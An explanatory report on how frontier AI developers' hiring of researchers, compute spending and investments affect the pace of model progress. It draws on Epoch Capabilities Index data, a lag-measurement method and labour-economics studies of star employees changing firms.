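# How hiring researchers and making large investments affect the pace of frontier AI development

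## What goes into a frontier model, and what companies buy to get one sooner

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability publicly available at the time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models or is trying to. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry, names five companies as the largest frontier developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

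Since 2025, AI companies have paid record sums for senior researchers, computing capacity, and stakes in the firms that supply data and infrastructure. Meta's 2025 purchases are the best-known example. A forecaster who reads such an announcement has to decide how many months, if any, to move the expected date of the company's next strong model, compared with the counterfactual in which the hire or investment didn't happen. A company that goes on a hiring drive will very likely release a better model within a year or so, but it would probably have done so anyway.

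In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full passage, in which he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If those gaps are right, a forecast that is off by three months can get the order of the leading companies wrong.

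### From small experiments to a released model

Frontier developers keep most of their methods secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data, code and training logs of a much smaller project, its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the build from start to finish. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It is well below the frontier, but developers build frontier models in broadly the same order.

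A team starts with small experiments to choose a recipe, which covers the model's design, the mix of data, and settings such as how strongly each batch of data changes the parameters. Testing every candidate recipe at full size would cost far too much, so the team trains small models and compares them. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and code, so a real improvement doesn't show up in their scores. The team dealt with this partly by measuring how well a small model predicts the relevant text, which starts to improve before the test scores do.

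*Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with the head of Anthropic's scaling team in the investor newsletter Air Street Press, describes such trials as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits its computing capacity to a big run. The trials can take more computation than the run itself. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a small-scale study of model designs, the search for good training settings took about 1.6×10²² arithmetic operations, roughly eleven times as many as one run with the chosen settings.

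Meanwhile, engineers prepare the training data. They collect web pages, academic papers and computer code, remove duplicates, and decide how much of each kind the model will see. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it.

The next step is the final training run, which produces the released model. Its first and largest part is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole mix. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material with a large share of mathematics and code; the team trained two copies in parallel and merged them. The model was then trained to handle long inputs on another 100 billion tokens, many of them from long documents.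 *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with 17.6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 750 billion of midtraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, helps developers forecast early how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A raw model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a usable one. The Olmo team first trained the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. Post-training is less predictable than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues write that its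 theory is less developed, so they had to run each stage several times to find good settings, and that instability on the cluster delayed the reinforcement learning runs by at least a day.

The Olmo build took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and the two stages after it, and 9 to post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the training recipe. After release, another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips produced a stronger version, Olmo 3.1.

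After training a model, a frontier developer tests it for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release it to the public. That decision can add weeks or months. Lotz lists paused model launches among the safety practices that Amodei says Anthropic has adopted.

Researchers, compute and data enter this sequence at different points. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next). Senior researchers matter most before the final training run, while the training recipe is still undecided, and again in post-training, which relies heavily on trial and error. The balance of their work is shifting because by May 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, while Anthropic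 still describes choosing problems as a human strength.

Compute means computing capacity, or the number of operations that capacity performs. Every stage of development uses it, and so does serving the finished model to customers, so researchers and customers compete for the same chips. Most of the data is bulk text for pretraining. Later stages need smaller amounts of more expensive material, such as problems with known answers and examples that people have written or graded. Outside firms supply some of this material. For example, Scale, a data company, hires workers to label and improve training data and to test models (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*).

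### What the money buys

Research compute is compute that a developer uses for experiments, trial runs and synthetic data (training text that models generate), rather than for the final training run or serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. They also found that final runs took about 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Research's share of the operations actually performed is probably lower than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long training run does.

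Company accounts rarely make this split. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. R&D here presumably includes final training runs, so it is broader than research compute. Compute allocation is one of three things Anthropic proposes to report to the public in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, because it indicates a developer's plans.

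Much of this research aims at algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given capability with less compute. A more efficient training method has the same effect as extra chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 such improvements to pretraining in two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In its developers' own tests, Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B, a model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on roughly a sixth as many tokens. Because training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, Olmo 3 also used about a sixth as much compute.

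Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest frontier developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. Developers can also rent compute, and several get most of theirs this way. The cloud company then records the data centre as capital expenditure, while the developer pays a running bill. Both kinds of spending have grown very fast. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

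Companies usually hire researchers one at a time, but they can also hire a whole team. In a licence-and-hire deal, a company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the firm. O'Brien reports that Amazon hired the chief executive and key employees of Adept, a San Francisco start-up, and licensed Adept's AI systems and datasets. Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection AI in a similar deal, and Google did the same with Character.AI.

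A minority stake is ownership of less than half of a company, with or without voting rights. For example, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025. A minority stake can come with a hire or a supply contract, in which case a forecaster has to separate the effect of the shares from the effect of the hire or contract.

### From purchase to earlier model

The simple argument for moving a forecast after one of these purchases runs as a chain:

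1. Money buys people and capacity.
2. People and capacity produce more research.
3. More research produces better models.
4. Better models arrive earlier.

Any of the four links can fail, even though they all sound like common sense. Testing them requires a scale for capability and a baseline for comparison, so the assessment has to begin by measuring pace, the rate at which capability rises.

A company may not get what its announcement suggests. Some researchers turn offers down, or accept and leave within the year. A data centre needs land, power and chips before it can train anything, and the company may pay long before the capacity is available. A stake in a supplier entitles the buyer to a share of the profits, but not necessarily to better data or priority over other customers. The steps of the judgement on turning money into usable computing capacity and on valuing a minority stake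 deal with these failures.

Hiring people and adding compute may also fail to produce more research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers supply the ideas and the code, compute runs the tests, and each is only as useful as the other allows. New hires also take up existing staff's time while they settle in. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much research the hires add and combine that with the compute available to them.

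More research can also fail to produce a better model, though the reasons are less obvious. An improvement that shows up in small experiments can vanish at full size. A new team may throw out its predecessors' recipe and spend months getting back to the same point. Or the extra research may go into products that have little to do with the company's next flagship. General reasoning can't settle how often this happens, so the estimate is tested against real companies by comparing what they bought with what they later released.

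A developer can use the gain from hiring or investment to release a stronger model on the original date instead of releasing one earlier. It can also hold a finished model back for safety testing, or restart a training run because it has found a better recipe. A late model may therefore mean that the purchase failed or that the company raised its target, and interpreting a delay requires telling these apart.

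Several partial failures can together remove most of the time a purchase would save, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer expects to finish its next model in twelve months, with eight months of experiments and data work, three of final training and one of testing. A purchase that raised research output by a quarter from the first day would shorten the eight months to 6.4 and save about seven weeks. If the new staff need four months to become productive, only the second half of the research speeds up, and the saving falls to three and a half weeks. If half of their extra output also goes to other projects, the saving falls to less than two weeks. An equally large purchase on the day final training began would hardly change the finish date, unless it brought chips that could join the run or people who could shorten post-training.

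A hire or purchase may also speed up one developer without changing when the best model anywhere arrives. When one frontier developer hires a researcher from another, the other loses that researcher's work, and when chips are scarce, the chips one buyer secures are unavailable to its rivals. But methods also spread between companies. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost, so research that one company paid for may speed up its rivals too. Whether a purchase speeds up the whole field therefore has to be judged separately, on its own evidence.

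## Measuring pace and choosing the comparison

A purchase may be said to have worked if the company's models improved, if the company reduced its lag (the number of months by which its best model trails the best model available), or if the best model anywhere arrived sooner. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. A company can improve with every release and still fall further behind because its rivals improve too. It can also go from far behind to nearly caught up without making the next record-setting model arrive any sooner.

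Testing all three claims requires a scale that lasts for years. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, doesn't last long enough. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which every strong model scores close to the maximum.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI links models through the benchmarks they share. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and models B and C both took a hard one. B's two scores indicate how much harder the hard test is, so Epoch AI can compare A with C even though they have no test in common. Epoch AI likens the resulting score to a chess player's Elo rating.

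Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is very good for distinguishing models near its own difficulty but almost useless for distinguishing models far above or below it.

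Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores. It uses no information about release dates, compute or companies, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that, before fitting, it corrects for lucky guesses and known errors in the tests, and takes each model's best result across settings.

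The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the distances between scores depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. This is a fair objection to treating one ten-point gain as equal to another, but it matters less for a forecast in months, which converts the points back into time.

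The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gets this figure from a straight line through the 13 models that set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line through the ten record-setting models without that ability, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

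In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 to 15 points a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate. The essay on the y-axis suggests that part of this acceleration may be an artefact of measurement. The two analyses give different dates for the change but nearly the same recent rate, which is all a forecaster needs to convert points into months.

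### Turning points into months

The quick method is to divide the gap by the trend. At 14 points a year, one point is worth about 26 days.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At a trend rate of 14 points a year, that 5-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress. The earlier analysis's range of 13 to 18 points a year gives a lead of 3.3 to 4.6 months.

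The trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September passes through about 168 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The model scored 174, which put it 6 points, or about five months, ahead of the line. But individual records scatter around the line, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for that date runs from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the very edge of that ordinary scatter, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic brought the frontier forward by 4.3 months.

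Accounting for rivals' releases shrinks the figure much further. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) places it alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. If OpenAI would have released Astra on the same day without Fable 5.2, the world would have waited about a week longer for a model of roughly that capability. The same calculation for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which set a record in November 2025, gives 23 days, the time until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it.

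The other method counts the months from the day the frontier first reached the score of a company's model to the model's release. It uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether ECI points are evenly spaced. But the frontier rises in steps, so a small change in a model's score can move the starting date by a whole step.

Epoch AI measured both kinds of gap for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The best open model trailed the best model of any kind by 8 points on average, or almost seven months at the current trend. Comparing the dates when models reached the same level gave a lag of four months. Part of the difference comes from a lenient rule that counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of resampled fits. When Epoch AI required the open model's central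 score to be higher than the older model's, the lag grew to six months.

Two models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, illustrate how the methods can point in opposite directions. The scores come from Epoch AI's September data.

| | Kimi K2 Thinking (6 November 2025) | Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 146.1 | 157.3 |
| Best score available that day | 150.3 | 162.5 |
| Gap to the best model, divided by the trend | 3.6 months | 4.4 months |
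| Time since the frontier first reached the score | 6.7 months | 4.4 months |
| Gap to the trend line, divided by the trend | 6.4 months | 5.2 months |

Moonshot improved by 11 points in just over eight months. Dividing the gap to the best model suggests that its lag grew, while matching dates suggests that it shrank by a third. The comparison is difficult because the frontier was well below its trend line in early November 2025. Twelve days after Kimi K2 Thinking came out, Gemini 3 Pro raised the best score to 153.1, and Moonshot's gap grew from 4.2 to 7 points with no change at Moonshot. Measured against the trend line, which smooths out such jumps, Moonshot gained about a month on the frontier.

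The choice of method matters less when the lag is long. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026, was about 16 months behind by either calculation. For a company a few months behind, it's safer to compute the lag both ways, and to average over several months as Epoch AI did, than to rely on the gap on one release day.

### What would have happened anyway

None of these calculations gives the effect of a purchase. For that, a forecaster needs the counterfactual score, which nobody can observe.

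Companies tend to make their largest purchases when they have fallen behind, which makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. A weak model is partly the result of bad luck, such as a training recipe that failed at full size, and the next attempt is likely to go better whoever works on it. A company that is behind can also copy methods that the leaders have already proved. Its managers may respond to a bad release by cancelling side projects as well as hiring. Labour economists call a similar pattern Ashenfelter's dip. People often join a training scheme just after their earnings have fallen, so part of the later rise would have happened without the scheme.

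One possible baseline is the company's own earlier trend. If its models gained 8 points a year before the purchase and 14 afterwards, the extra 6 points a year might be the purchase's effect. But a developer releases only a few major models a year, so the earlier trend is estimated from a handful of scores. The whole industry can also change pace at once. A company that hired a famous researcher in September 2024 could have doubled its rate of improvement because it adopted reasoning methods along with everyone else. Gradual changes are even harder to separate from the effect of a purchase. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the underlying research looked only for a single sharp break, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

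To account for industry-wide changes, the forecaster subtracts the average gain of a comparison group of similar companies from the buyer's gain over the same period, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The table provides data for one such year, again from Epoch AI's September data, comparing each developer's best score on 13 August 2025 with its best on the same day in 2026.

| Developer | August 2025 | August 2026 | Gain | Gap to the best model, 2025 | Gap to the best model, 2026 |
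|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18.0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 16.8 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 11.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Mistral | 135.3 | 142.5 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

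Every developer improved in 2025, but of the seven that were behind, only Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek closed any of the gap. The seven gained 12.5 points on average, and the top score among all models rose by the same amount, so the average gap didn't shrink. A company that closed a large gap that year therefore did something the average follower didn't. Meta trailed by 17 points in August 2025, a larger gap than any of the seven had.

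The seven companies gained between 7 and 18 points, so an effect of a year would stand out in this comparison, but an effect of two months would not. For example, a buyer that gained 15 points would be 2.5 points above the average, which is about two months of trend progress. But Anthropic and Moonshot both gained more than that, so the buyer's lead could not be distinguished from ordinary differences between developers.

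The comparison is better for ruling claims out than for confirming them. If a buyer gains no more than similar companies did, it is hard to argue that the purchase transformed its research, unless the company would otherwise have collapsed. If the buyer gains much more, something unusual happened there, but we can't tell what from the comparison. For example, if a company hires researchers, doubles its computing capacity and replaces its managers in the same summer, we can't separate the effects of the three changes using its scores alone.

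The companies in the comparison group were presumably also hiring researchers and adding chips, so the calculation estimates the effect of hiring and investing more than they did. It overstates the buyer's gain if the buyer hired researchers away from those companies, because losing them slows the comparison group, and understates it if the buyer's methods leaked to the group.

A model released a few weeks after a hire mostly reflects earlier work and belongs in the "before" period. If the buyer had already begun to pull ahead in those weeks, the purchase can't fully explain its lead. A forecaster can also run the same calculation on dates when the company bought nothing. If those dates often show "effects" of three months, a three-month effect after a real purchase is weak evidence that the purchase changed the pace.

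### How the measurement goes wrong

Faults in the underlying scores and dates affect even a well-chosen comparison. Most of these faults leave signs that a forecaster can look for.

- Developers can train their models towards the benchmarks, or publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but its FAQ accepts that the index may overestimate some models. The usual sign is a model that does well on public tests and worse on private ones. Epoch AI reports this pattern for open-weight models, whose true lag may therefore be longer than four months. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

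- A developer's strongest model may be one that it hasn't released. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A lag measured against public models is then too short. Outsiders may notice only when the company mentions an internal model or its next release makes an unusually large jump.

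- Scores change after the fact. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can move although nobody has altered the model. In the data behind its open-weight study, GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 159.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6. By September the scores were 161.7 and 154.6, and the gap between the same two models had grown from about 2.3 months to 6.1. GPT-6 Astra moved as well: Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166, three points below the November figure. Both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition of the index. They should also come from the same version, because Anthropic keeps an internal one with many benchmarks of its own, and a reference entry titled *Epoch AI* warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

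- The uncertainty can be wider than the gap. Kimi K3's 90 per cent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Matching dates at the two ends gives a lag of anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months, before counting the uncertainty in the models it is matched against. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, when each had an interval about 6 points wide.

- The ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, with a record 170 on mathematics, but behind it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) traces the same strength in software through most generations of Claude. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, while rating it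 poor at software engineering. A company that hires a team of coding specialists might gain several months in software and hardly move on the general index.

- Release dates reflect business choices as well as technical progress. Google DeepMind's best model in the August 2026 comparison came from Flash, its line of smaller models, so the score partly reflects which product the company chose to release first. Epoch AI's data dates the first publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. Counting from the earlier date would add almost four months to the lag of any company that later matched it, although OpenAI may have kept improving the model in between.

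## Estimating how much research new hires add

Capability scores are available only after a model's release, which may come a year after the hiring. To judge a hiring drive when it is announced, a forecaster has to estimate how many of the hires will do research, how soon they will be productive, how long they will stay and what they already know.

### How fast developers hire, and what they pay

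*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong essay, uses Epoch AI's staff counts to calculate that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.7 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 3. The essay's main estimates of yearly growth are factors of 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind. Market-research firms often give higher employee counts than news articles do, and the essay's author could not explain why.

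Comparing staff sizes across companies is even harder. Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains that its counts for a company like Google cover only the main AI division, while its total for OpenAI includes staff such as lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, whom Google employs in other divisions. According to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the underlying records come from both official disclosures and press reports, and each has a confidence rating.

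Most new employees at these companies don't do research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12 per cent of open positions at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. These shares are rough because a posting can lead to ten hires or none, but they are low enough to rule out using total headcount to measure research staff. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that recruiting and personnel staff alone were 9.2 per cent of employees at six AI developers.

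Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, has better figures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that this group has grown by about 97 per cent a year at OpenAI, 152 per cent at Anthropic and 27 per cent at DeepMind. At OpenAI's rate, a team of 400 would add 60 people in two to three months of ordinary hiring. An announcement of 60 hires therefore means much less at a company whose research staff was already doubling each year than at one whose research staff had stopped growing.

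Reported pay is less reliable than headcount. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees that only a few candidates for very senior posts might be offered such sums, and that the offers weren't simply signing bonuses. Neither executive was a neutral source. A reported figure may also combine salary, bonus and several years of shares, so $100 million over four years would be $25 million a year, and less if the person leaves early or the shares fall. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), citing another outlet, Tech Planet, reports that annual packages for elite specialists in China have reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million.

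Even an accurate pay figure would reflect the employer's hopes more than the researcher's output, because a company may also pay to keep someone away from a rival. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports that Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. If he is right about their talent, colleagues who do similar work can be offered very different pay.

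### Who stays and who moves

The most widely quoted retention figures come from an earlier report by SignalFire (2025). They give the share of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The table adds the yearly departure rate that each share implies, and Zeki's count of research hires per research departure.

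| Developer | Still there after two years | Implied departures a year | Research hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The retention shares cover all employees and mostly predate the pay offers of summer 2025, and SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update them. Zeki's ratios are newer and cover research staff, but a company that hires very fast will have a high ratio even if many people leave. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at their average rates, the ratios would mean that OpenAI lost about 21 per cent of its research staff in a year and Anthropic about 7 per cent, measured against the staff at the start of that year. The OpenAI figure is close to SignalFire's. A departure rate of 10 to 20 per cent a year is a reasonable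 starting point for a new hire at a frontier developer.

People who leave AI labs mostly go to direct competitors. Zeki found that 25 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. SignalFire had earlier found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews.

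Comparing specialists' shares of leavers and joiners can mislead when a lab hires more people than it loses. Nolan reports a "net loss" at DeepMind in language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2 per cent of leavers specialised in them against 15.6 per cent of joiners. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it would have lost 19 such specialists and gained about 31. Their number probably still grew, though DeepMind may have lost experience, which a headcount doesn't measure.

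### How much of a researcher's output moves

The closest measurements of how people perform after changing employers come from other professions. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine, using the votes of professional investors, ranked them among the best in an industry. They compared the analysts' rankings before and after each change of employer.

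Star analysts' performance fell by about 20 per cent on average after they moved and had not recovered five years later. Those who moved between banks with similar resources did worse for only two years, then caught up with analysts who had stayed. Those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one did worst. A later academic paper, *Can They Take It With Them?*, reports no significant decline among analysts who moved to a better-equipped firm or brought teammates along. About 36 per cent of the hired stars left within three years, and another 29 per cent left in the following two.

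Changing employers was easier for the analysts than it is for AI researchers. Most analysts stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients. An AI researcher who changes company loses access to the old code, data and experimental results, and has to learn a new computing cluster, so their output may fall more in the first months. On the other hand, an analyst's ranking by clients partly reflects the bank's sales force, and research teams have no equivalent. The study also leaves out the value of the confidential methods a new hire knows, which may be the main reason an AI company hires them. The study's comparison between kinds of move applies best to AI research. A researcher who goes from one well-equipped developer to another should lose less than one who goes to a company with few chips and poor tools.

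Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, measured how much star scientists contribute to other people's work. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and followed 5,267 pairings of these stars with their co-authors. They matched each surviving co-author to a living star's co-author with a similar career age and a similar record up to the date of the death. Sudden deaths suit this design because they remove scientists from projects by chance, whereas a researcher who changes jobs may leave a project that was already failing.

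After a star died, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. Each star had 47 co-authors in the data, so their combined loss equalled the output of roughly two to four co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own papers. The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on closely related topics. It was no steeper when the star had been well connected to the main public funder, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas rather than help with funding.

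University scientists run separate laboratories, while researchers at a frontier developer share code and contribute to one model. A good idea may therefore reach more colleagues, and faster, at a developer. But the study measures how much people lose when an established collaborator disappears. A new employer gains that much only after the newcomer has built equally good working relationships.

For licence-and-hire deals and acquisitions, the most useful evidence is on departures. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used American census records on 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 acquired workers with regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching them on earnings, age and gender. In the first year after the purchase year, 34 per cent of the acquired workers left, against 12 per cent of the regular hires. The gap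 narrowed later, to about 15 percentage points over three years. High earners were especially likely to leave.

Kim attributes the gap to acquired staff not having chosen their new employer, unlike regular hires. He supports this by showing that acquired workers left more often when the start-up was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, while this difference didn't make regular hires more likely to leave. The records don't separate resignations from dismissals, although he excluded people who worked for the buyer for fewer than two quarters.

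In a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up's leaders negotiate their own move and the buyer makes offers to selected staff, so fewer should leave than in Kim's sample. His main results exclude founders. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, reports a smaller gap where the founding team stayed intact, where workers had been at the start-up longer, and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. However, people who keep to their old group in a separate unit may contribute little to a frontier developer's main model.

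### What a newcomer brings and costs

New hires contribute fastest through what they already know. Someone who has worked on a frontier model knows which changes to the training recipe still worked at full scale and which ones wasted months. Companies rarely publish their failures, and they have become slower to publish their successes. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Contracts forbid departing researchers to take code or documents, but researchers still remember which approaches failed. This knowledge loses value as methods change and rivals rediscover them. Non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time, therefore reduce its value by delaying when they can start.

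A researcher with good judgement about experiments adds to output for as long as they stay. Suppose a team has enough chips to test 100 ideas a quarter, and five of them work. A researcher whose advice raises that to six increases the team's improvements by a fifth without new hardware. As AI takes over more of the programming, such judgement makes up more of a researcher's value. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. A person who can direct many agents well may add more than any of the older studies suggest, while one whose main skill was writing code may add less.

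Prominent hires also attract others. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers who leave to found companies bring some of their friends. One bank in Groysberg and colleagues' study hired 20 executives within six months of recruiting a star, and overpaid many of them. A forecaster should count the followers when they sign, and not again as part of the star's value.

But researchers who change employers also lose familiar tools and colleagues. An analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days on a request that an assistant at Merrill would have handled in under an hour. AI researchers also depend on internal tests, data-processing software and the engineers who keep a cluster running. Hiring a whole team preserves some of these relationships, which is consistent with the finding that analysts who moved with colleagues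 maintained their performance better.

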